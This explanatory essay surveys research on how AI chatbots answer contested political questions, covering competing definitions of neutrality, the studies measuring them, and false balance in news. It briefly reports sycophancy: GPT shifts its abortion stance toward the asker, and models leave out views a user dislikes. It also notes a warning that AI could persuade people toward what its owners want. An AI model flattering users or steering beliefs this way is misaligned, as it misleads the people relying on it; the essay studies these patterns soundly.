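# Using AI to Improve Public Discourse: Balanced Summaries, Steelmanning and Trusted Reporting on Contested Topics

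## Contested questions and the AI systems people ask about them

A contested question is one on which large groups of informed people disagree, over facts, values or both. Examples include whether abortion should be legal and whether Catalonia should leave Spain. People have long taken such questions to newspapers, relatives and search engines, and a growing number now ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Several companies, academics and non-profit groups want to use these systems to improve public argument, for instance by summarising a dispute in a way both sides accept, or by presenting an unpopular view as ably as its supporters would. Their work raises the practical question of which designs help people understand a dispute and judge it well, and the harder question of how to tell whether a design does this.

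### Where a chatbot's answer comes from

Every chatbot runs on a language model, an AI system that produces text. Developers build the model in stages, which *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) describes for political scientists. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word or piece of a word across huge collections of text. The resulting model contains a great deal of information but makes a poor assistant. Asked for the capital of France, it may respond by asking for the capital of Germany, as if it were continuing a list of quiz questions.

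Post-training turns a pretrained model into one that answers questions. Developers first train it on examples of prompts paired with good responses. Human raters then rank several answers to the same prompt from best to worst, and a second model learns to predict their rankings. The developers adjust the first model until the second scores its answers highly. Raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so this step also encourages sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

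The finished product adds more layers. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions before the user's first message, and filters may block a request or alter a reply. Many chatbots also search the web and add the pages they find to the text the model works from, so the answer depends partly on which pages the search returns. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) used a system prompt to tell OpenAI's GPT-4.1 which party to support and whether to agree with the person it was talking to. A few lines were enough to give the model a party, but the instruction to disagree had to be longer than the one to agree, because the model otherwise became too accommodating, a habit that probably came from post-training.

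Researchers dispute which stage of training most affects a model's political lean. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training text of three families of open models. Most of it had no political lean, but every collection had 1.7 to 6.3 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones. Across eight policy issues, the lean of the text closely matched the lean of the models' answers (a correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match), and most models showed this pattern before post-training.

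Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They gave seven small open models invented incidents between two countries, such as the shooting down of a stray military aircraft, and made them choose which side had acted more justifiably. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral about China before post-training and favoured it at odds of about 18 to 1 afterwards. Six of the seven models shifted for or against China as one would expect from the developer's home country, although that could be chance. Both results could be right, because Ceron and colleagues looked mostly at domestic issues such as welfare and migration, while Bladon and Bent looked at sympathies between states. Post-training may change a model's sympathies between states but leave its views on domestic issues much as the training text made them.

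Whatever the mix of causes, developers facing the same question end up with different answers. Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems, in versions current in July 2026. The scripted users were identical except for a randomly assigned political identity, which they let slip in small talk before asking their question. All six systems went along with the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza. On abortion they diverged:

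- OpenAI's GPT took a position and moved it towards whoever was asking.
- Google's Gemma declined to take one for anybody.
- Anthropic's Claude took one with strongly conservative users 35 percent of the time, and with almost no one else.
- xAI's Grok accommodated conservatives only.

Every system could do what a user asked when the topic was pizza, so Timoneda concludes that restraint on abortion is a policy rather than an inability. That seems right if "policy" includes habits that emerged in training without anyone choosing them. Developers write rules about political answers, but an outsider usually can't tell whether a behaviour came from a rule, a rater's preferences or the training text. A chatbot's answer to a political question is therefore partly a design choice and partly a side effect that the developer has chosen not to change.

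### Facts, values and questions that mix them

Some contested questions are about facts. Economists disagree about whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, and better data could in principle settle it. Others are about values. Two people could agree on every medical fact about pregnancy and still disagree about whether a foetus has a claim that outweighs the woman's. Most policy questions mix the two. An argument about gun control is partly about how many deaths a stricter law would prevent and partly about how to weigh preventing them against the freedom to own a gun.

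A good answer depends on the kind of question. For a factual dispute, readers need the evidence and some sense of its strength. Evidence alone can't settle a dispute over values, so readers need a clear account of what each side cares about and why. A mixed question has to be separated into its factual and value parts first, or people will keep trading statistics when they really disagree about a value such as liberty.

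Public disagreement alone doesn't make a question contested in this sense. Many people doubt that humans are warming the climate, but the scientific evidence is not evenly split, and Timoneda's scoring reflects that. On a scale from 0 to 10, the target for an answer about abortion is the neutral range from 4 to 6, while the target for climate change is 10. Someone has to make these classifications, and they are not always obvious. Timoneda counts an answer that recommends resolving the Catalonia question within the constitutional framework as leaning towards the unionists, even though it sounds like neutral advice about procedure. This is sensible, since Spain's constitution declares the nation indivisible.

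### How an experiment measures a change of mind

A randomized experiment can test whether a conversation with a chatbot changes beliefs. Researchers ask participants how strongly they hold a belief, then randomly assign them either to have the conversation being tested or to join a control group. With enough participants, the two groups start out alike on average, so if they later differ by more than chance would produce, the difference can be attributed to the conversation. Comparing people who already use chatbots with people who don't isn't enough, because they also differ in age, interests and much else.

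The control group usually has a task too. In the studies behind *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), some participants talked with a bot playing a supporter of the other party, while any controls who chatted discussed cats and dogs. Comparing the two kinds of chat separates the effect of the political content from the effect of chatting with a machine.

Results are reported in several units that are easy to confuse. If 40 percent of the control group supports a policy and 44 percent of the treated group does, the effect is 4 percentage points, or a relative increase of 10 percent. The same distinction applies to belief scales. Timoneda cites an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which AI dialogues reduced conspiracy beliefs by approximately 20 percent. For someone who began at 80 on a 100-point scale, a 20 percent fall is 16 points, to 64, while a 20-point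 fall would end at 60.

Studies also use different scales, and to compare them researchers often report a standardized effect, most commonly Cohen's d:

d = (average of treated group − average of control group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. If the treated group ends up 5 points higher on a 100-point scale and the standard deviation is 25, d is 0.2. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average treated person is then above about 58 percent of the control group. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. These labels need some caution because d depends on how much people already disagreed. With a standard deviation of 10, the same 5 points would give a d of 0.5.

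An average shift of 5 points might also mean that everyone moved a little or that one person in ten moved 50 points. Neither unit shows whether people moved towards the truth. To find that out, researchers need a question with a known answer or a separate test of understanding, and disputes over values have no known answer.

### How many people ask

A minority of US adults get news from chatbots, but the share is growing. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey from August 2026 in which 15 percent of adults got news this way at least sometimes, up from 9 percent in 2025. Another 20 percent did so rarely and 65 percent never. Only 1 percent named chatbots as their preferred source. The results depend a good deal on how the question is worded. In the February survey for Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), only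 13 percent of adults said they ever use chatbots to get news, while 42 percent said they use them to search for information, which could easily include questions about a tax or a war.

The Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for its annual *Digital News Report* (2026). Weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7 to 10 percent in a year, according to its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), with much of the growth in Asia, Africa and Latin America. Press Gazette, a trade publication, noted that the same data showed no rise in Britain or the United States, so the increase Pew later found in the United States may be recent, or Pew may have asked a different question.

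Many people who use chatbots for news want help judging it as well as getting it. Among these users, 42 percent ask follow-up questions and 33 percent ask whether a source is reliable. Forty-four percent of them trust news from chatbots, compared with 17 percent of non-users.

Fewer people use chatbots directly for politics. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) found that 8 percent of US adults were using them for election information just before the 2026 midterms. Of that 8 percent, 76 percent looked for candidates' positions, 71 percent checked claims they had seen elsewhere, and 40 percent wanted suggestions on how to decide whom to vote for, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), from the local outlet FingerLakes1.com. That last group is about 3 percent of all adults. In the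 poll for Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 63 percent of respondents were not comfortable using a chatbot to help pick a candidate.

These numbers leave out people who read AI answers without ever opening a chatbot. Eddy (2026) reports in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* that about 77 percent of US adults see these summaries at least sometimes, and 59 percent see them often or extremely often. Google doesn't show summaries for some searches about breaking news, but a search for the background to a dispute can still produce one. So the first AI-written account of a contested question that most people see will probably be one they didn't ask for.

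### The hope and the fear

Lukas Finnveden sets out a detailed version of the hopeful case in two essays for the research organisation Forethought, *Project ideas* (2024) and *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). "Epistemics" here means how people and societies come to believe things. Finnveden expects AI to take over much of the work of finding things out and passing them on, and sees several ways this could leave people better informed. Societies can already converge on questions where the evidence is overwhelming, and cheap, competent machine labour could produce evidence that strong on much harder questions. Researchers can also control what an AI has seen far more easily than what a person has seen, so they can test a method on questions whose answers the AI has never seen. If the method keeps getting those right, they have some reason to trust it on questions that nobody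 can check yet.

Finnveden also argues for starting early. In many controversies, nobody yet knows which side AI-based methods will favour, so opponents might agree in advance to give those methods weight. Once the results are known, the side they go against will have a reason to reject the method.

The testing argument is strongest for forecasts and other factual questions. It is much weaker for values because, as Finnveden accepts, there is little objective standard to test against. So even if the hope comes true, it may settle the factual part of a policy dispute and leave the disagreement over values unresolved.

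The same essays also warn that an AI with more practice at conversation than any human has had could become more persuasive than any human, and that people's beliefs might then depend less on what is true than on what the system's owners want. People might also ask their AI assistants to shield them from views they now find repugnant, some of which could be correct. The underlying problem is that it is easier to measure whether someone has been persuaded than whether they have been persuaded of something true. Developers improve what they can measure, so without deliberate effort, AI systems are likely to become better at persuading people than at informing them.

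So far there is modest evidence for both. Ceron and colleagues cite a British study which found that around 13 percent of eligible voters may have used chatbots to inform their choice, and that doing so improved political knowledge about as much as searching the web. That is a real benefit, though well short of what Finnveden hopes for. On the other side, experimenters have shifted people's candidate preferences with AI conversations. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates on the eve of the midterms. In *AI's got news for you*, the British think tank IPPR criticizes the "invisible editorial choices" that AI companies make about news. Readers can compare two newspapers, but chatbot users see only their own conversation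 and can't tell when someone with different politics got a different answer.

A careful designer of AI systems that answer contested questions wants the answers to be fair to each side, accurate, widely read and respectful of the reader's judgement, but these aims can conflict. Giving two positions equal room misleads people when the evidence strongly favours one of them. A blunt correction may be accurate but drive away the readers who hold the mistaken view. A carefully qualified account may reach hardly anyone, while a punchier version without the qualifications spreads. A persuasive system could lead many people to a true belief by methods they would resent if they could see them.

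## What makes an answer politically neutral

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether abortion should be legal. The chatbot might recommend a fifteen-week limit as a compromise, or decline to discuss the subject. It might list a dozen positions, from a total ban to no legal limits, or give one short paragraph to each of the two main sides. All four replies could pass for neutral, and researchers have proposed definitions of neutrality that would favour each of them. A developer who trains a model to meet the wrong definition could end up with a chatbot that passes its tests but doesn't help its users.

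### The centre of a political quiz

The simplest test of neutrality is to give the model a political questionnaire written for people. The Political Compass Test, for example, asks whether the respondent agrees with a series of statements and converts the answers into two scores, one from economic left to economic right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. By this definition, a neutral model scores near the middle of both. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) notes that models generally land in the left-libertarian corner instead. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that proprietary models were markedly more culturally progressive than models whose developers publish the weights.

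The middle of the scale is also a position. A fifteen-week limit on abortion is fairly centrist by American standards, but it would satisfy neither a person who thinks abortion is killing nor a person who thinks the decision belongs to the woman alone. A model could also score in the middle by holding strong views that cancel out, such as opposing abortion and favouring legalizing drugs. Sakhawat and colleagues conclude that a single axis is not enough to describe a model's politics. That seems right, but more axes would only add more midpoints, and nobody has shown that any of them is neutral.

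Quizzes also measure a behaviour that users rarely see, since most people ask open questions and get paragraphs back. *POW* (2025) got more information from the same test by pushing 28 models to voice the most extreme positions they would accept, which gives a range for each model. A range can reveal that a model will never argue against legal abortion, even on request, which a single score would hide. However, it doesn't show what the model tells someone who asks a question without pushing it.

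### Answers in which readers see no slant

By one definition, an answer is politically neutral if people see no slant in it. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall tested this by putting 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showing the answers to more than 10,000 people in the United States. These readers compared answers in pairs and judged which way, if any, they leaned (Harrison 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*).

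On 18 of the 30 questions, readers thought nearly all the models leaned left. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, so Republican readers alone don't account for the result. Readers perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, about four times that of Google's, which were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later round with models released by late summer 2025. Readers rated xAI's Grok the most left-leaning, although its owner, Elon Musk, campaigns against "woke" AI. They saw a noticeable left lean in every model except Google's Gemini. Republicans, Democrats and independents all rated answers highest for quality when readers saw them as unslanted. This is encouraging because it suggests that people want more from a chatbot than agreement.

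But defining neutrality as the absence of slant makes it too easy to achieve. Refusing to discuss abortion favours neither party but helps nobody, and the same is true of saying only that abortion is a complex issue on which thoughtful people differ. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, the answers contained more words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex", and readers trusted them more. Some of these answers were good, including one from a Google model that set out strong arguments for and against the death penalty. But a model could learn to use such words without giving the arguments, and measuring slant alone wouldn't reveal the difference.

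The measure can also mark down a factually correct answer. Harrison reports Hall's own caution that such an answer may not look neutral to every reader.

### Coverage of every reasonable view

A refusal does badly under a third definition, which rewards an answer for the views it includes. The Overton window is the range of positions that a society treats as reasonable at a given time. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, call an answer Overton-pluralistic if it represents every view in that window, and they score it by the share it manages:

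coverage = views in the window that the answer represents ÷ all views in the window

Each view counts once, however few people hold it. A weighted version counts each view in proportion to its support. A model's overall score is the average of its scores across all questions.

To find out which views exist, the researchers recruited 1,208 Americans and gave each three questions from a pool of 60. Participants wrote a short statement of their opinion and voted on statements by other people. An algorithm then grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one view. Participants also read answers from eight models and rated, from 1 to 5, how well each represented their perspective. A view counted as represented if the people who held it rated the answer at least 4 on average.

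One of the questions was about gun control, and none was about abortion. Participants expressed six views on gun control. About 61 percent of them wanted stricter laws, and about 5 percent combined support for regulation with support for gun rights. An answer that represented only those two groups would have a coverage of 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33, and a weighted coverage of about 0.66. OpenAI's o4-mini got these scores, and the other seven models scored zero.

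Across all 60 questions, the models averaged 0.39 after adjustment for question difficulty. Only 69 percent of the views were well represented in at least one of the eight answers to the relevant question. These figures may be low partly because the algorithm divides people so finely. It found 17 views on defunding the police and 19 on firing government workers, and no answer of ordinary length could represent 19 views well.

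This definition fails to account for length. Adding a view can raise an answer's score and can never directly lower it, so the catalogue of a dozen positions on abortion would score very well even if nobody read to the end. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that a system can look more pluralistic simply by generating views that have no support. Poole-Dayan and colleagues take their list of views from real people, so such views don't raise an answer's score under their method, but they don't lower it either.

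Coverage also depends on what information the model has about the user. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) compared models' answers with the range of claims people had made in natural discussions, and found that the answers covered less of that range once a user had revealed a belief. This is sycophancy by omission, where the model leaves out some of what the user wouldn't like, without necessarily saying anything false or agreeing with the user.

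When Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with the slant ratings from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall for the same questions, models that covered more views tended to look more slanted (a correlation of −0.41). Only seven models appear in both datasets, so a correlation of that size could easily be chance. One of the seven, o4-mini, had by far the best coverage on the political questions, but readers in the slant study ranked it the second most slanted model. A bland answer that covers fewer views can look fair because it leaves out what readers would object to.

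### Maximum equal approval

Jonathan Stray, a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, proposed a fourth definition called maximum equal approval. In his original version, an answer is neutral if as many people as possible on each side would say it fairly includes their perspective, and the same percentage on each side approves. Stray compares this to a measurable version of Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy. An AI that never changed anyone's mind would not be neutral under this definition, because it would have to hide good arguments.

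Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) defined the idea formally in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. For a prompt x and a possible answer y, let s1(x, y) be the approval the answer gets from one side of the dispute, and s2(x, y) the approval it gets from the other. Their definition identifies the neutral answer in two steps.

The first step discards every answer that could be improved for one side at no cost to the other. An answer y survives only if there is no alternative y′ such that s1(x, y′) ≥ s1(x, y) and s2(x, y′) ≥ s2(x, y), with at least one of the two strictly greater. The surviving answers make up the Pareto frontier, P(x). The second step picks the answer on the frontier with the smallest gap between the sides:

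y* = arg min |s1(x, y) − s2(x, y)|, for y in P(x)

Here "arg min" means the answer that makes the expression smallest. If small changes of wording can shift approval slightly in either direction, the frontier should include an answer with s1 = s2. It can't include two such answers with different scores, because both sides would approve more of the higher-scoring one, and the other would then not be on the frontier.

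The order of the steps matters because, without the first, an answer that everybody hated equally would count as perfectly neutral. If a refusal to discuss abortion scored 0.3 with both sides, its gap would be zero, but the first step would eliminate the refusal if any other answer scored 0.6 with both.

Average scores from the study that accompanies the definition show how this works. Participants rated their agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response", and the researchers converted their replies to a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree). A score of 0.68 therefore means that the average reply was a little short of "agree" (0.75), not that 68 percent of people approved. In the table, one response beats another if it scores at least as high with both sides and higher with one of them.

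| Response | Conservative side | Liberal side | Beaten by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | none |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | none |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | none |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | none |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | none |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | GPT balanced, Claude |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | Claude, GPT default |
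| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | GPT balanced, Claude, Gemini, GPT default |

Grok's default answers and GPT's balanced answers both have a gap of only 0.01, but only GPT's are neutral in this sense. Both sides preferred several alternatives to Grok's answers. Claude's default answers, for example, scored 0.04 higher with conservatives and 0.09 higher with liberals. GPT's balanced answers are one of five kinds of response on the frontier, and they have the smallest gap of the five.

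These averages only illustrate the method. Stray and colleagues ran the test separately for each issue, and averages can mislead. Grok's default answers pleased liberals more on abortion and universal basic income, and conservatives more on deportation and taxing the wealthy. So its near-perfect average equality comes partly from opposite leans cancelling out, as can happen with a centrist quiz score.

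### Testing the definition on 20 American issues

The study covered 20 policy questions that depend on values, including abortion, the death penalty and school vouchers. For each issue, the researchers divided participants into sides by their answers to one standard survey question, such as whether abortion should be legal. This is better than dividing them by party, because most participants held a mix of liberal and conservative positions. A Democrat who opposes abortion, for example, belongs on the conservative side of that issue.

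The prompts came from Reddit and were lightly edited. Each issue had ten, ranging from neutral questions such as "Should Abortion be legal?" to angry or leading ones on both sides. Each of the 200 prompts got eight responses of about 150 words, for a total of 1,600 responses. Five of the eight were default answers, one each from OpenAI's GPT 5.4, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Meta's Llama Maverick and the non-reasoning version of xAI's Grok 4.1. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, so the results for particular companies may already be out of date.

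GPT wrote the other three responses, one arguing for the policy, one arguing against it, and one balanced. It made the balanced answer by condensing the two one-sided responses into paragraphs of equal length and adding a short opening and a closing remark about the trade-offs. The "for" side came first in half of the balanced answers. The other companies' models never received the same instructions, so the success of the balanced answer is evidence for the format rather than for GPT.

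The study had 7,434 participants in the United States. Each stated a position on four issues and read one randomly chosen response on each, without knowing which model had written it. They rated each response on seven statements and explained in their own words what they liked or disliked. This produced 208,152 ratings, but only about 19 people read each response, which is probably too few to judge any single answer. The formal definition applies to one prompt at a time, but with so few readers, the study tests whether a type of answer tends to be neutral on an issue.

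The balanced answer reached the frontier on 17 of the 20 issues and was the most neutral of the eight answers on 12. The GPT and Gemini defaults were each the most neutral on three issues, and Claude's on two. People who disagree strongly about a policy can still like the same description of the dispute. On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The best answers on school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech reached 0.70 with both. Agreement was harder to reach on abortion and healthcare.

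Four of the five defaults leaned liberal overall, GPT's most strongly. Grok's did not, which is hard to reconcile with Hall's finding that Grok was the most left-slanted model of 2025. But the two results come from different versions of Grok and different measures, and readers can see a left slant in an answer that liberals don't particularly like. The leans also varied by issue, and most defaults did better with conservatives on school vouchers and hate speech.

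Charged prompts lowered approval, especially for the defaults. Models may handle angry questions badly, but the participants were reading somebody else's angry question, and some may also have marked down reasonable replies because they disliked the question.

A balanced answer is of little use if people abandon it for one that takes their side, so the researchers also measured how much approval was lost when an answer was balanced. On average the loss was small. Conservatives' approval fell from 0.74 for an answer on their side to 0.68 for the balanced one, and liberals' fell from 0.75 to 0.69. Agreement that the response was fair fell by no more than 2 percent. Abortion was the main exception, with a loss of 26 percent among conservatives. Among liberals, the largest loss that Stray and colleagues single out was 14 percent, on moving money from the police to social services. They attribute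 such losses to people who object to the other side appearing at all, and one participant's comment on school vouchers supports this: "There are not two sides of this coin". Someone who regards abortion as killing may object to any respectful paragraph in its defence, and better wording is unlikely to change that.

Participants rarely disliked an answer strongly, giving very low ratings to 7 percent of the default answers they read, 14 percent of the one-sided answers and 4 percent of the balanced ones. The researchers used a language model to sort the reasons. Among people who disliked a default answer, 49 percent complained that it was one-sided and 43 percent that it oversimplified the issue. Others said that it ignored the user's perspective, or that it applied cost-benefit reasoning to moral questions, which they found dehumanizing. Surprisingly, 45 percent of the people who disliked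 a balanced answer still called it one-sided, even though half of it argued for their own side. They were also more likely to call it confusing than those who disliked a default answer, and 10 percent complained of false balance, compared with 6 percent for the defaults.

### The argument that neutrality is impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no answer can be fully neutral. One reason, as noted above, is that the midpoint between left and right is itself a political position. Another is that neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everybody ranks highly. Saying nothing isn't neutral either, because inaction favours whichever side is already stronger. For example, a chatbot that won't discuss abortion law slightly helps opponents of abortion where it is banned and supporters of abortion rights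 where it is legal.

They also doubt that anyone could verify neutrality. The effects of an answer are too uncertain to measure fully, and a developer's intentions are hidden. Finally, the people who choose the training text and rate the answers bring their own biases. Even a model that was neutral on average would sometimes produce a slanted reply, because its output is partly random.

Borrowing from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways of approximating it. The first four concern a single answer, the next three a whole system, and the last the whole market:

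- Refusal means declining to answer. It is safe and clear, but frustrating.
- Avoidance offers related information instead, such as what the law on abortion currently is.
- Reasonable pluralism sets out all the reasonable views, at the risk of overloading the reader.
- Output transparency allows a biased answer as long as a label says so.
- Uniform neutrality gives the same answer whoever is asking.
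- Reflective neutrality matches the politics of the user.
- System transparency means publishing a model's known leanings, perhaps as a "political nutrition label".
- Neutrality through diversity relies on many systems with different biases, as a free press relies on many newspapers.

Some of these are hard to recognize as neutrality. Uniform and reflective neutrality contradict each other, and reflective neutrality is close to what Timoneda observed when GPT moved its position on abortion towards that of whoever was asking. Calling this neutral seems a mistake, because two neighbours could use the same chatbot and become more certain of opposite conclusions, each believing they had consulted an impartial source. Fisher and colleagues accept that such a system might reinforce people's biases, but they also count the greater control it gives users as a benefit.

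The researchers tested the first four categories on models from 2024 and early 2025, all since replaced. They wanted pluralist answers to questions of political opinion, and GPT-4o gave them 99 percent of the time. They wanted direct answers to questions about rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave pluralist answers to 69 percent of these. A tendency toward balance is of little use if the model applies it to the wrong questions. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a summary of this work for policymakers, reports that openly available models showed more political bias than proprietary ones and engaged more readily with harmful requests.

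The impossibility argument refutes any claim that an answer is neutral from every point of view. It is a weaker objection to maximum equal approval, which only requires neutrality between named groups of people at a particular time, and which a survey can check. But deciding which groups count as sides is a political choice. On abortion, the study grouped people who want it legal in every case with people who want it legal in most, so an answer could please the average member of that side and still ignore one of the two groups. Stray and colleagues suggest deriving the sides from the distribution of public opinion, so that any sufficiently large and cohesive group is represented. That would be more principled than choosing them by hand, though someone would still have to set the number of sides and decide whose opinions to survey.

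Giving each side equal weight is also a choice, since a side with 10 percent of the public then counts as much as a side with 90 percent. Stray and colleagues argue that this protects minorities, which is their reply to the objection that formal equality between unequal groups preserves the status quo. But it protects unpopular minorities just as well as oppressed ones, and the definition provides no way to tell them apart.

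### Whether approval is the right thing to measure

The case for judging neutrality by approval starts from the view that neutrality is meant to keep the trust of both sides. Stray and colleagues take this view from research on conflict mediation, and they would rather have some sources that everybody trusts than a separate source for each camp. In their data, people who approved of an answer also tended to say that they trusted the AI and would use it again. If trust is the goal, approval is an obvious measure. But someone who asks about abortion law presumably also wants to understand the dispute, and approval is a much less direct measure of understanding.

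Both sides may approve of an answer because it is pleasant. For example, a reply might say that people on both sides of the abortion debate care deeply about human dignity, that their convictions deserve respect and that the user is wise to think carefully. This reply contains no argument and would offend hardly anybody. Maximum equal approval rules it out only if a more substantial answer scores higher with at least one side and no lower with the other. If flattery scores 0.72 with both sides and a good summary scores 0.68, flattery counts as the neutral answer. The study's eight types of response did not include intentional refusals or deliberately empty answers, so nobody knows how well either would do. Adding both would be cheap and very informative.

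Stray and colleagues expect readers to object to a weak version of their own case and to misleading claims from the other side, so an answer that avoids both objections should contain the strongest fair arguments for each side. The table gives this some support. When GPT argued only for the opposing side, approval was about 0.2 lower than for the balanced answer. Removing the other side's case from a balanced answer raised approval by only 0.06. People seem to care more about seeing their own view than about not seeing their opponents'. An answer with no arguments for either side might therefore score poorly, but the evidence for this is indirect because the one-sided answers also argued against the reader.

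The hostile media effect, a well-replicated finding about news, suggests the opposite. People with strong opinions tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against them, and the complaints about the balanced answers fit this pattern. If readers resent a strong opposing argument more than they enjoy a strong argument for their own side, a model trained for joint approval would learn to weaken both, because each side would accept a weaker version of its own case in exchange for a weaker version of the other. Comparing balanced answers that use strong arguments with ones that use weak arguments would show whether this happens.

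Another reason for caution is that participants' ratings all rose and fell together, whether they were judging an answer's fairness, its bias, its inclusion of their own view, how well it summarized the issue or whether they approved of it. Stray and colleagues take this as evidence that they measured one stable attitude, and earlier studies of news credibility found the same. But readers can like a summary that isn't good, and most can't notice that an argument is missing if they have never heard it. If their rating of the summary mostly reflects how much they liked the answer, more questions of this kind won't show whether it informed them. A separate test could, for example by checking whether readers on each side can afterwards explain what the other side believes and why.

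The study showed the same answers to people on both sides, so flattery tailored to one person is harder to catch with its method. A chatbot that remembers its users can give opponents of abortion one answer and supporters another, and each group may rate the answer it sees highly. To detect this, researchers would have to show each side what the chatbot told the other.

The study also covered only disputes over values. Stray and colleagues suspect that having to satisfy both sides would also make answers more accurate, because people object to being misled, but they leave this for future work. People object only to errors they can recognize, so if both sides share a false belief, the answer with maximum equal approval may well repeat it.

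## False balance when the evidence favours one side

An answer that both sides approve of equally can still mislead them. Suppose researchers divided people by whether they think vaccines cause autism, and looked for the answer both groups liked equally. A plain statement that vaccines don't cause autism would please one group and annoy the other, so the researchers would probably end up with something vaguer, such as a respectful paragraph for each side. That would be false balance, presenting two sides as equally supported when the evidence clearly favours one.

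Whether balance is false depends on the question. Terzian (2025), in *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance*, describes a 2018 BBC local radio programme on whether climate change is real. The producers invited Rupert Read, a Green Party campaigner, to debate Philip Foster, who denied it. About 97 percent of scientists accepted climate change at the time, and Read refused to take part. But Foster was also campaigning to repeal Britain's Climate Change Act, and the two could have debated that fairly. Whether a country should legally commit itself to cutting emissions depends partly on values, and informed people disagree about it.

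### Climate change in the newspapers

*Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004), the best-known study of false balance, sampled 636 articles on global warming that four leading American newspapers, including the *New York Times*, ran between 1988 and 2002. Of the 340 that dealt with the causes of warming, 53 percent gave roughly equal attention to human activity and to the idea that the warming was entirely natural. Another 35 percent reported both views but stressed the human contribution, which Boykoff and Boykoff considered closest to the science. The remaining 12 percent were split evenly between articles that mentioned only human causes and articles that stressed doubts about them. Most coverage followed the scientists in 1988 and 1989, but it shifted to balance in 1990, as warming became a political issue and a small group of sceptics began to attract press attention.

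Boykoff and Boykoff also found that, on what to do about warming, 78 percent of newspaper articles gave similar attention to cautious, voluntary measures and to urgent, compulsory ones. They called this bias too, because they saw general agreement among scientists that compulsory action was necessary. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008), a blog post, objects that this confuses what the science says with what ought to be done. That seems right, so only the 53 percent figure measures false balance. Scientists can estimate how much warming a tonne of carbon dioxide causes, but the case for compulsory cuts also depends on who should pay and how much people today owe to later generations.

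Counting articles doesn't show what readers came to believe, either. An earlier post on Inkstain cites surveys in which the American public already accepted the scientific consensus, despite the balanced coverage.

Climate reporting has since improved a great deal. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) examined 17 newspapers in five English-speaking countries from 2005 to 2019. Of 2,662 articles that dealt with the causes of climate change, 90 percent were accurate, 6 percent were falsely balanced and 4 percent denied or played down the human role. The 6 percent can be compared only roughly with the 53 percent reported in 2004, because the later study covered different newspapers and included letters and editorials. Still, the 2004 figure is out of date as a description of today's press, though McAllister and colleagues found that people often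 cite it that way.

False balance still turns up in newer stories. In September 2025, President Trump warned of a link between autism and paracetamol (acetaminophen) use in pregnancy. According to *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a 2026 review, news coverage presented his warning and scientists' rebuttals as equally valid.

### Whether readers can correct for it

A journalist might hope to avoid false balance by quoting both sides and adding that most experts agree with one of them. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested a version of this remedy that gave exact percentages. Each of 393 Americans read one statement about economics and saw what percentage of a panel of leading economists agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. The panel was nearly unanimous on two of the four statements and split on the other two. In one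 near-unanimous case, 93 percent agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel economy rules for cars, and 2 percent disagreed. Some participants saw only the percentages, while others also read a short comment from one economist on each side.

On the near-unanimous statements, people who read the comments saw less agreement among the economists, even though everybody had the exact figures. They were also less inclined to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. On the split statements, the comments changed little. Showing the percentages before or after the comments made no difference to perceived agreement, so a chatbot probably can't fix the problem just by moving the expert count to the top.

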